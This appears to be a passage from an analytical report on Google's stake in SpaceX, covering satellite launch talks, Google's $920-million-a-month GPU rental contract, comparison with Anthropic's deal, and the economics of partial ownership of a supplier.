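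If the New Glenn flight goes ahead as Google's first heavy-lift launch, SpaceX can get only smaller launches before then, and the two satellites planned for 2027 are the obvious candidates. Planet has used SpaceX's rideshare flights for years, so another one would not be surprising. Like the October flight, it would be little evidence of a wider partnership.

A contract could also exist without being public. A single launch, at around $100 million, would be about half a percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, and launching satellites is its ordinary business, so SpaceX might not have to announce such an order to shareholders. An order for dozens of Starship flights would be much harder to leave out of its reports. The lack of news is therefore stronger evidence against a large contract than against a small one.

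It is also unclear whether the talks have ended. SpaceX may have competed for the 2029 flight and lost. Customers often book large launches two or three years ahead, which would fit talks in May 2026, and the Journal's source said Google was talking to several companies. But the talks may instead have been about Starship launches in the 2030s, when Google hopes to build something much larger, and in that case they could still be going on.

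## Where do the two companies compete in AI, and why does Google rent chips from SpaceX?

Google and SpaceX both sell AI models, coding tools and computing power, and both want to put data centers in orbit. Google rents chips from SpaceX anyway, because demand for its AI products has outgrown its own data centers. SpaceX has more chips than Grok needs, and it now takes in more money from renting them out than from launching rockets.

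### AI models

In its prospectus, SpaceX names Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as Grok's peers and describes Grok as one of the "fastest-advancing frontier models". Frontier models are the most capable of their time. SpaceX's main evidence for this speed is that Grok reached the frontier on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, within two years of its first release. That is weak evidence of how Grok now compares with Gemini.

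In August, many people ranked SpaceX fourth in the AI race, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). SpaceX hoped that Grok-5, a larger model it was training at Colossus II when it went public, would help it catch up.

Grok has a lot of users, mainly because SpaceX builds it into X. About 117 million people used its AI features in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. That was about a fifth of the 550 million monthly users of Grok and X combined. SpaceX also sells Grok to businesses, where it competes with Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for AI agents.

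So far, SpaceX's growth in AI has come mostly from its data centers. AI revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.56 billion in the second, including $1.6 billion from new contracts to rent out computing (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Revenue from everything else, including Grok and X, grew by about 17%, to $960 million. The new contracts made up about 92% of the increase but only 62% of second-quarter AI revenue, so The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* overstates when it attributes almost all of SpaceX's AI revenue to renting out GPUs.

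### Coding tools

Writing software is one of the most valuable uses of AI, and xAI had fallen behind in it, according to *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by The Straits Times (the headline amount is in Singapore dollars). Google's Gemini models also write code, so the two companies compete for programmers as customers.

SpaceX tried to catch up by buying Cursor, a popular AI coding tool made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to give Cursor computing power, and the two planned to improve Grok together. SpaceX also got an option to buy the startup for $60 billion in stock, and would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees if it declined. It agreed to the purchase before the end of June.

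SpaceX wanted Cursor's data as well as its customers. Programmers who use the tool leave a record of what they asked for, what the AI wrote and how they corrected it. SpaceX expects this record to help it train Grok.

The price was high, at 20 to 30 times Cursor's annual revenue according to *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026). That implies revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion. Tully also estimated that the new shares would dilute SpaceX's shareholders by about 3.5%. This would reduce Google's stake from about 4.2% to 4.1% to help pay for a competitor to Google's own products.

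### Renting out computing power

Google is by far the larger company in this market. Google Cloud's backlog (orders not yet recorded as revenue) nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion, according to Alphabet's last results before the June contract. SpaceX signed $14.1 billion in computing contracts in the second quarter.

SpaceX is growing quickly from this small base. Its computing capacity rose from 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later. Besides Google and Anthropic, its customers include the startup Reflection AI, according to ICTbusiness.

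The two companies compete for only some customers. Google mostly rents out computing along with storage, software and its own models, while SpaceX's known contracts are for very large blocks of Nvidia chips. Few companies need blocks that large, and those that do are mostly SpaceX's rivals in AI models.

### SpaceX's plan for orbit

SpaceX's orbital plan is much larger than Google's. The Wall Street Journal's May story on the launch talks, republished by To Vima, says SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites but doesn't say whether the regulator had approved the application.

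In the prospectus, SpaceX goes further and mentions "potentially millions of satellites". That fits its goal of launching about a million tons of satellites a year, or a million satellites if each weighed one ton. SpaceX estimates that its current satellites last three to five years, so it would have to keep replacing them.

SpaceX's factories are far from ready for this. Its plant in Redmond, Washington, built about 70 Starlink satellites a week between December 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, a million satellites would take about 275 years to build. SpaceX plans to build the AI satellites in Bastrop, Texas, where it expected to more than double the size of its factory in 2026.

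SpaceX told IPO investors that computing in orbit is "incredibly difficult" and that no other company can do it on a large scale any time soon. It argues that an AI satellite is an evolved Starlink satellite, and believes it has already solved the hardest part. SpaceX already builds satellites in large numbers, steers them around one another and connects them with more than 23,000 lasers. The Starlink network could also carry the AI satellites' data to the ground.

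That is doubtful, because Starlink satellites don't do the work of a data center. Based on an estimate by Google's researchers, a Starlink v2 mini generates about 49 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX's target for its AI satellites is more than twice that, 100 kilowatts per ton, even though they would also have to carry chips and the radiators to cool them. There is good evidence that SpaceX can build and run a large fleet, but much less that it can make a data center that light.

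SpaceX also told investors that its satellites could eventually compute more cheaply than data centers on Earth, but it gave no date. To supply the chips, it is planning a factory project called Terafab with Tesla and Intel. The long-term goal is to make a terawatt of computing hardware a year, ten times what SpaceX wants to launch from Earth each year. To reach that scale, SpaceX proposes building satellites on the Moon and launching them from there.

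These plans were important to the IPO. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* points out that SpaceX valued all the markets it could serve at $28.5 trillion a year and assigned 93% of that to AI. Most of the AI figure is for business software, and only $2.4 trillion is for AI infrastructure, on the ground or in space. Morningstar contrasts this pitch with SpaceX's 2025 results, in which the AI business brought in just 6.7% of revenue if X's older advertising business is left out.

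Musk has a personal reason to pursue the orbital plan. About 300 million shares he has not yet earned depend partly on it, and they would be worth about $40 billion at the December 4 share price.

SpaceX expects its launch business to let it put the newest AI chips to work sooner than "competitors without such access". Google is one of those competitors because it has to buy every launch for Project Suncatcher from another company.

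Google already has a prototype in orbit, while SpaceX doesn't expect to launch its first AI satellites before 2028. Neither company sells computing from orbit yet, so they are competing to win investors' confidence and gain engineering experience.

According to Bloomberg's article on the chip-rental contract, republished by The Straits Times, a person familiar with the matter said in May that the companies were discussing launching Google's test products for orbital data centers. If so, the talks may have been about prototypes like the one that flew in October, not hundreds of Starship flights.

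### The chip-rental contract

On June 5, 2026, a week before its shares began trading, SpaceX disclosed that Google would rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from it, along with ordinary processors, memory and other parts. Google would pay a reduced fee through September while SpaceX brought the chips online. It would then pay the full fee of $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, or about $30.4 billion over 33 months.

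The first month of payments is October 2026, according to the filing as quoted in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026). The Straits Times gives it as October 2025, which is a misprint. Another version of the same article, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), has "October this year". The total also fits only the later date, since payments from October 2025 would come to more than $41 billion and Bloomberg reported about $30 billion.

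The rent is about $8,360 per GPU per month, or $11.50 an hour if the chip is always available. Over the full term, Google would pay about $276,000 per GPU. Nvidia's AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so renting them is probably an expensive way to get almost three years of computing, even after adding the cost of power, buildings and networking to the purchase price.

However, after December 31, 2026, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to Techstrong IT. If Google gave notice at the first opportunity, it would leave around the end of March 2027, after six full payments totaling about $5.5 billion. Capefearadvisors also argues that the contract commits Google to much less than $30 billion.

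These exit terms probably explain why SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales when its contracts with Google and Anthropic could bring in about $75 billion. Anthropic can also leave with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so by the same reasoning, its minimum commitment from May 2026 includes about four full payments, or $5 billion. That brings the two companies' committed full payments to about $10.5 billion. Their reduced fees during the first months and SpaceX's other customers could account for the rest of the $14.1 billion.

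### Why Google needs more chips

Google said demand for Gemini Enterprise had been "even higher than we expected". A spokesperson called the agreement short-term, so Google apparently wants the capacity only until it has enough of its own. Google Cloud's growing backlog supports this explanation.

Google designs its own chips but can still face a shortage, because it needs other companies to manufacture them and needs buildings, cooling and electricity to run them. SpaceX says a 100-megawatt data center usually takes about two years to build. Google would need one of roughly that size. Bloomberg estimated that the rented GPUs would use well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 75,000 homes.

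SpaceX offered a much shorter wait. It had opened the first part of Colossus in 122 days by converting an old factory, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days. It also generates some of its own power from natural gas, so it depends less on a grid connection. For Google, renting expensive chips for a few months could be better than turning customers away or making them wait.

The rent is also small compared with Alphabet's own spending on data centers and other long-lasting equipment, which averaged about $17 billion a month in the third quarter, more than 18 times as much. The contract is therefore not evidence that Google is giving up on its own chips or buildings.

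### Why SpaceX has chips to rent out

xAI built its data centers to train and run Grok, but Grok does not use all of them. Morningstar describes the Anthropic agreement as a way to earn money from "dormant capacity". SpaceX said in June that it had enough computing for its own models as well as its customers.

The chips that Google and Anthropic rent from SpaceX would need roughly 40% of the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX had at the end of June. This estimate is based on the Journal's report that more than 220,000 GPUs for Anthropic would use 300 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 325,000 GPUs that SpaceX later listed for Anthropic would need about 440 megawatts and Google's chips about 150, though Google's chips may not use the same amount of power as Anthropic's.

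SpaceX also needed the money because its AI business was unprofitable and its data center spending kept growing. In the second quarter of 2026, AI accounted for $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion that SpaceX spent on equipment, according to ICTbusiness. At their full fees, Google and Anthropic pay $6.5 billion a quarter, which would cover about 40% of the AI spending.

A third reason is that SpaceX can take the capacity back. It told investors that its agreement with Anthropic lets it do this if it needs the capacity for its own projects, and the 90-day notice period in Google's contract gives it the same option. Google is therefore relying on a competitor that could reclaim the chips for Grok, though this is less of a problem if Google really needs them only for a short time.

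The contracts also improved SpaceX's case to investors just before its IPO. Bloomberg wrote that SpaceX wanted to turn its AI business into a provider of computing infrastructure. Two well-known AI companies had agreed to pay for that infrastructure, even though both had better-regarded models than SpaceX.

### Whether SpaceX delivered on time

SpaceX had until September 30 to give Google access to the chips. If it missed the date, it had one more month to deliver before Google could end the contract. Google could also keep the chips that were ready and pay a lower fee, according to Techstrong IT.

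SpaceX probably delivered on time, or close to it, but neither company is known to have confirmed this. SpaceX's third-quarter results provide some evidence. On October 20, it reported $7.56 billion in revenue from its AI business, which it had renamed "Super Intelligence". *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Google among the customers whose leases contributed to that revenue.

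SpaceX did not say how much came from Google, but a rough calculation suggests the amount was large. Anthropic's full fee is $3.75 billion a quarter. Grok, X and the other older AI businesses brought in about $960 million in the second quarter, and Cursor might add up to $750 million. That leaves about $2.1 billion for Google's reduced fee, other computing customers and any growth at Grok and X. Google was therefore probably using many of the chips before the deadline.

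Later news also suggests that Google has kept the agreement. On December 1, Milwaukee Sun's *Google eyes more SpaceX computing capacity, Musk says* reported that Google already pays $920 million a month, though that figure may only restate the contract. No reports have said that Google ended the agreement or reduced its order, and SpaceX would have had to tell shareholders if it lost such a large customer.

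### The agreement with Anthropic

Google was the second of SpaceX's AI rivals to rent chips from it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a similar agreement in May 2026. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it is a shareholder in both SpaceX and SpaceX's largest known computing customer.

The Journal first reported that Anthropic would get more than 220,000 GPUs by the end of May. SpaceX's June prospectus gives about 325,000 across Colossus and Colossus II. The table uses the prospectus figure.

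| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Nvidia GPUs | about 110,000 | about 325,000 |
| Full monthly fee | $920 million | $1.25 billion |
| Fee per GPU per month | about $8,360 | about $3,850 |
| Fee per GPU per hour | about $11.50 | about $5.30 |
| Period at the full fee | October 2026 to June 2029 | July 2026 to May 2029 |
| Total over the full term | about $30 billion | nearly $45 billion |
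| Earliest notice to leave | after December 31, 2026 | after three months |

Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic. Root concludes in *Inside Alphabet's Massive $920 Million Monthly AI Deal With SpaceX* that the price of AI computing seems to be rising. (Root gives Anthropic's fee as $1.5 billion a month, but the article's price per chip matches a fee of $1.25 billion.) Rising demand may explain part of the gap, but the price of the same chip is unlikely to have doubled in about a month.

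Google may be getting newer chips. Nvidia's models differ greatly in speed and price, and neither contract's published terms identify the models. Anthropic may also have received a discount for renting three times as many chips. The price gap therefore doesn't show that Google got a worse deal or that SpaceX charges its shareholder extra.

As part of the agreement, Anthropic expressed interest in developing orbital data centers with SpaceX, but it did not order any. The contract summary in SpaceX's prospectus covers only chips on the ground. The published terms of Google's contract don't mention orbit, and Google has its own orbital data center project. Anthropic could become a customer for SpaceX's satellites, while Google would more likely need only the rockets.

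Google and Anthropic together would pay SpaceX about $26 billion a year. That is 1.4 times SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 and more than six times what it earned from launches that year. Even a large launch contract with Google would probably have been worth much less to SpaceX than the chip-rental contract. At about $100 million per flight, one month of Google's rent would pay for nine Falcon 9 launches.

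### Musk's statement in November

On November 28, 2026, Musk wrote on X that "Google has expressed interest in renting more compute from us". He was replying to a user who compared Google and Anthropic as customers, and he added that he wasn't sure which would buy more. He gave no amount, price or date (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants to rent more computing power from SpaceX*).

Google did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, but Bloomberg sent it on a Saturday, so the lack of an answer means little. Popa wrote that The Next Web had not independently confirmed any talks about more capacity.

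Musk's statement is plausible, since demand had already exceeded Google's expectations. But he also had reasons to publicize the interest. SpaceX's shares had fallen by about 12% in a month, and the company plans to spend more than $74 billion on new computing facilities in Texas and Arizona, according to the Milwaukee Sun. It will need customers for any computing capacity there that Grok doesn't use.

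Google can also express interest without spending anything. A new contract would be much stronger evidence, as would Google continuing to rent its current chips after it gains the right to give notice in January 2027.

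## What did the stake give each side reason to do?

If Google bought a $100 million launch from SpaceX, it would get back about $2 million through its stake, too little to determine its choice of rocket. A rise in SpaceX's share price would be worth much more to Google, but a single launch contract is unlikely to cause one. Most of SpaceX's reasons for wanting Google as a customer had nothing to do with Google's shares.

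### The rebate on a launch

A company that owns part of its supplier gets back some of what it pays, because it owns the same share of the supplier's profit. This rebate is about *s* × *m* × *P*, where *s* is the company's stake, *m* is the supplier's profit margin and *P* is the price. In May 2026, after the xAI merger but before the IPO, Google owned about 5% of SpaceX. At a 40% margin, its rebate on a $100 million launch would have been 0.05 × 0.40 × $100 million, or $2 million. Google's stake has since shrunk, which reduces the rebate to about $1.7 million.

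The 40% is an assumption, since SpaceX doesn't publish its profit on individual launches. The relevant margin counts only the added costs of one more flight, so it could be higher for a reused rocket. But even at 75%, the rebate would be less than $4 million. Unless SpaceX paid a dividend, Google would get the rebate only as a slight increase in the value of its SpaceX shares.

A $100 million offer from SpaceX is therefore about as good for Google as a $98 million offer from another company. That could break a tie between two similar rockets, but a better launch date or a wider cargo section could easily be worth more than $2 million. The rebate stays at 2% of the price for larger orders. On $4 billion of launches, enough for a gigawatt of computing at Google's target price, it would be $80 million, and a competitor could match it with a 2% discount.

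The rebate is also tiny compared with the usual changes in the value of Google's SpaceX shares. *Alphabet Q3持仓出炉* (金融界, 2026) reports that Alphabet's portfolio of US-listed stock, nearly all of it SpaceX, fell from about $99.1 billion to $88.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and attributes this more to falling prices than to withdrawals. The drop was more than 5,000 times the rebate. Google holds 555 million SpaceX shares, according to 界面, so a one-cent rise in the share price is worth about $5.6 million to it.

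### Could a launch contract raise SpaceX's share price?

If a contract with Google raised SpaceX's value by 1%, Google would gain far more than the rebate. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 1% rise is $17.5 billion, and a 5% stake would gain $875 million, enough to pay for eight launches.

The profit from one launch could not justify a $17.5 billion rise in SpaceX's value. At a 40% margin, SpaceX would earn $40 million per launch, so it would need more than 400 launches to earn that much. The contract would have to change what investors believe about SpaceX's future. If they attributed a tenth of its value, $175 billion, to orbital data centers, the news would have to raise their valuation of that business by 10%.

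That isn't impossible, especially for an order of dozens of Starship flights. But investors could read the news as good or bad for SpaceX, because a launch order from Google would support SpaceX's case for computing in orbit but also help a rich competitor get there.

Share prices can't show how investors would have reacted. SpaceX was still private when the Wall Street Journal reported the talks. It was public when Google announced its Blue Origin launch, but its shares fell by about 12% that month, so an effect of 1% would be hard to detect.

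Good news before the IPO could also have helped Google by raising the price at which SpaceX sold its new shares. At a 1% higher price, SpaceX would have raised about $750 million more, and Google's part of that extra cash would have been a little over $30 million. Google would have kept this gain even if the share price fell later, because the new investors would already have paid. But the gain is much smaller than the $875 million, and it required a contract that SpaceX could announce before it set the IPO price.

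### What the lock-up does to the motive

The lock-up kept Google from selling its shares right after the IPO, so a brief jump in the price in June would have earned it nothing. Google could benefit only if the rise lasted until it was free to sell, or if it held the shares for years while SpaceX became more valuable. It therefore had little reason to sign a contract just to lift the share price, but it still had reason to help SpaceX succeed in the long run.

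More than 900 million SpaceX shares came out of lock-up on August 6, according to *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here's what to know* (Towfighi, 2026). If any were Google's, Google doesn't seem to have sold them, since its holding grew slightly that quarter.

Google will have a stronger motive to lift SpaceX's share price once the general lock-up ends in December 2026, because it could then sell during a temporary rise. But securities law restricts trading on important information that the public doesn't have, and an unannounced contract large enough to move the price would probably count.

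Alphabet's managers might care about paper gains even if the company doesn't sell its SpaceX shares, because the gains count toward its profits. Ehsan wrote that SpaceX's falling share price cut Alphabet's third-quarter earnings per share by 55 cents. But investors seem to pay more attention to the rest of the business. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading when it published those results, and 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) attributes the fall to disappointing revenue and adjusted earnings per share. Adjusted earnings usually exclude gains and losses like those on SpaceX.

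The people who choose a rocket may not think much about the stake either. The Project Suncatcher team needs working satellites, and a gain on SpaceX stock appears in Alphabet's accounts, not in the project's budget. Donald Harrison, who worked at Google and sat on SpaceX's board, could see both sides better than most. Neither company has said what part, if any, he played in the launch talks.

### Competing with a company it partly owns

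Google's stake also gives it a slight reason to compete less hard with SpaceX. If Google wins a customer from Grok, SpaceX loses the profit from that customer, and Google bears part of the loss as a shareholder. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) provides a framework that treats this problem much like a merger between competitors, but separates a financial interest in the other company's profits from control over its decisions, which a full merger combines.

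An owner with only a financial interest in another company acts as if it were maximizing its own profit plus its share of the other company's profit. Suppose Google takes $100 million of yearly business from Grok, and either company would earn a 40% profit on it. Google gains $40 million and loses $2 million through its shares, so it keeps 95% of its original incentive to compete. It loses nothing through its shares if the customer would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

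Economists also use this approach to extend the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures how concentrated a market is by adding the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. A stake without control raises the extended version by *s* times that product. If Google had 20% of some AI market and SpaceX 5%, a merger would add 200 points and a 5% stake would add 5. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, an increase of more than 100 points in a concentrated market is a warning sign.

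The same logic applies to Google's choice of launch company. Ordering launches from Blue Origin would help a competitor of SpaceX and could eventually push launch prices down, which would hurt Google as a SpaceX shareholder but help it as a buyer. SpaceX's launch business had revenue of about $4.1 billion in 2025, so a 10% fall in prices would reduce that by about $410 million a year, and Google's share of the loss would be about $20 million. Google would save more than that once it spent over $200 million a year on launches, about the price of two large rocket launches. If its orbital plans grow at all, Google has more to gain from lower launch prices than from SpaceX's launch profits.

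### What the theory predicts for a supplier

Economists call a non-controlling stake in a supplier "passive backward ownership". Such a stake doesn't necessarily make supplies cheaper for the owner. The owner's share of the supplier's profit acts as a rebate on its purchases, but the supplier still wants to maximize its own profit and can raise its price to take the rebate back.

In an example from *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* (Hunold and Stahl, 2016), a supplier with no production costs charges two competing retailers 100 per unit, the same price they would pay elsewhere. One retailer then buys a right to 25% of the supplier's profit. It now gets back a quarter of what it pays, so its effective price falls to 75. The supplier can then charge that retailer 133, which brings its effective price back to about 100 and gives it no reason to leave.

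If a launch cost SpaceX $60 million and another company charged $100 million for a suitable launch, SpaceX could charge Google about $102.1 million. Google would get $2.1 million back through its 5% stake, leaving it no better off than with the other company. To do this, SpaceX would need to know roughly what Google's alternative cost and be able to set a price specifically for Google. That is realistic for a dedicated launch, where the two sides negotiate, but less so for a rideshare place at a listed price, where Google would keep the small rebate from its stake.

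Hunold and Stahl find that such a stake can also raise prices for the final customers. The retailer in the example earns money whenever its competitor buys from the same supplier, so it loses less when it raises its prices and some customers switch to the competitor. Similarly, Google profits a little from every satellite that SpaceX launches for one of Google's competitors.

An earlier paper by Greenlee and Raskovich (2006) found no effect on final prices. In their model, as Hunold and Stahl summarize it, the supplier is a monopolist that must charge all its customers the same price, and demand falls in a straight line as prices rise. Hunold and Stahl's model has competing suppliers that can charge each buyer a different price, which is closer to the market for large launches in 2026. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether final prices rise, but the stake doesn't lower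 them in either model.

A small stake can have benefits that the price doesn't reflect. Gonçalves quotes Greenlee and Raskovich's suggestion that partial ownership can "align the interests of the target and acquirer" and encourage investments that would otherwise be risky. For example, if Google designed satellites that fit only in Starship, it would face what economists call a hold-up problem: SpaceX could later demand a higher price because no other rocket could launch them.

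A customer that owns a stake in its supplier loses less from hold-up because it gets part of any overcharge back. Levy (2024), in *Partial ownership, control, and investment in vertical relationships*, finds that a purely financial stake encourages both companies to invest in their relationship. Partial control can backfire, because the owner is tempted to abuse it and the partner then invests less. Google, with less than 1% of the votes, is much closer to the purely financial case. But with a 5% stake, it would recover only five cents of every extra dollar SpaceX charged, so having a second launch option protects it far better.

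Google would probably need influence over SpaceX's decisions for the stake to produce a real discount. Hunold and Schluetter model such influence as if the supplier owned part of its shareholder, and so had reason to consider the shareholder's profits as well as its own. Harrison's board seat was the most likely source of such influence, but Musk controlled the board, and Harrison had a legal duty to put SpaceX's interests first.

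### How good the evidence for the theory is

The models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Gans and Wolak (2012), cited by Hunold and Stahl, studied a large Australian electricity retailer that bought a stake in a power plant, and estimated that the purchase raised wholesale electricity prices significantly. This fits the prediction that passive stakes raise prices, but electricity markets are unusual and the study covers only one purchase.

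O'Brien and Waehrer are more skeptical. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), they reviewed research on big investment funds that own small stakes in competing companies and concluded that the harm to competition was not well established. Google's incentives are more direct because it is a competitor rather than a fund, but the same caution about small stakes applies.

It is also not unusual to own part of a supplier and buy little from it. Most companies in the US that buy into potential suppliers don't then receive goods from them, according to a 2014 study by Atalay and colleagues that Hunold and Stahl cite. The incentive models leave out the simplest reason to own SpaceX stock, that it might rise in value.

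### SpaceX's reasons for and against

SpaceX would make about $40 million in profit from a launch whether or not Google owned a stake in the company. Its main reasons to sell Google launches were that profit and, before the IPO, the value of having a famous customer.

SpaceX's main reason not to launch Google's satellites was that they could one day compete with its own. Starship flights will also be scarce at first, and SpaceX needs them for Starlink and its planned AI satellites. Selling Google an early flight could delay SpaceX's own plans, and that delay might cost SpaceX more than the launch earned.

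But SpaceX would gain from refusing to launch Google's satellites mainly if no other suitable rocket were available. Otherwise, Google could before long reach orbit with a competitor, and its money would help that competitor improve its rocket. A launch contract would earn SpaceX money from Google's project whether or not SpaceX's own satellites succeed.

Google's stake gives SpaceX one additional reason to stay on good terms with Google. Google owns about 555 million shares, almost exactly as many as SpaceX sold in the main part of its IPO. Selling them all quickly could make it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money or buy companies with its stock. But selling that way would also hurt Google, so Google has reason to be patient even without a favorable launch contract.

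### Launches for competitors that own no stake

SpaceX has launched satellites for companies that compete directly with Starlink, its most profitable business. One is OneWeb, which grew out of WorldVu, Greg Wyler's satellite company. OneWeb relied on Russian rockets until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and its space agency set conditions that OneWeb would not accept. By March 21, OneWeb had an agreement with SpaceX. The first 40 satellites under that agreement flew on a Falcon 9 that December.

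Amazon was slower to turn to SpaceX. In April 2022, it ordered up to 83 launches for its satellite internet service, now called Amazon Leo, from three other companies, including Blue Origin. A pension fund that owned Amazon stock sued in 2023, arguing that the directors had failed to consider SpaceX properly. That December, Amazon bought three Falcon 9 launches, all of which flew in 2025. Wall reported that Amazon has since ordered 120 New Glenn launches, so buying launches from SpaceX did not stop it from ordering more from a competitor.

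Neither OneWeb nor Amazon is known to have owned a large stake in SpaceX, so Google didn't need its shares to get a launch. SpaceX has reasons to serve competitors whether or not they own its shares. They pay for launches, and SpaceX launches so much of the world's satellite mass that refusing them could draw antitrust scrutiny.

These cases are less informative about price and priority. Neither company's contract terms are public, so Google could still have received a better offer than either company did. Starlink was also far ahead of both when SpaceX agreed to launch their satellites, while nobody has a large lead in orbital computing. SpaceX might offer less favorable terms to a competitor that could still overtake it.

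### The criticism of circular deals

Some investors and analysts worry that AI companies are raising one another's value by trading with companies they partly own. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money largely for data centers full of Nvidia chips. Around 2000, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent customers money to buy the equipment and lost billions when many of those customers failed.

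Google's dealings with SpaceX differ in that Google invested its $900 million in 2015, so SpaceX is not paying Google with money that Google has just put in. The dealings are circular in their effect on SpaceX's valuation. Google pays SpaceX to rent chips, which raises SpaceX's revenue. If investors then pay more for SpaceX's shares, Alphabet records a gain.

This effect could in theory be larger than the rent. At the IPO, investors valued SpaceX at about 94 times its 2025 revenue. If they valued Google's rent of $11 billion a year the same way, it would add $1 trillion to SpaceX's value and about $50 billion to a 5% stake. Investors shouldn't do that, because Google will soon be able to leave the contract with 90 days' notice and SpaceX has to keep buying new chips. At five times revenue, Google's gain would be $2.8 billion, or a quarter of one year's rent. Google would also get that gain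 only once, while it pays the rent every month.

Google also owns a stake in Anthropic, which also rents chips from SpaceX, for $15 billion a year, so some of the money Google has invested in Anthropic may end up as SpaceX revenue. If investors lost faith in AI, all three companies could lose value at once.

These companies deliver real services, as their defenders usually point out, and that is a good answer to the charge that the sales are a sham. Google needs the rented chips to serve its cloud customers, and a rocket launch clearly succeeds or fails at putting a satellite in orbit. But this does less to answer the worry about valuations, because investors can still pay too much for a company whose revenue is real but depends on a few closely connected customers.

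A single launch would add little to this problem because it costs much less than the chips, but an order for hundreds of Starship flights would add much more.

### What one would expect to see

A large influence would be easier to detect than a small one. If the stake changed Google's costs by only 2%, outsiders could not distinguish that from no influence, because neither company publishes its launch prices. The table lists what to expect under each possibility.

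| | The stake mattered a lot | It mattered a little | It didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's choice of rocket | SpaceX, even if another offer is clearly better | SpaceX if the offers are nearly equal | The best offer from any company |
| Price Google pays SpaceX | Far from what similar customers pay | Within about 2% of it | The same |
| SpaceX's treatment of competitors without a stake | It refuses them or makes them wait | It serves them, but Google gets slightly better terms | It serves them on the same terms |
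| Timing | A large contract before the IPO, or just before Google sells shares | No clear pattern | Google orders when its satellites need a launch |
| After Google's stake shrinks or it loses its board seat | Google buys much less from SpaceX | Hardly any change | No change |
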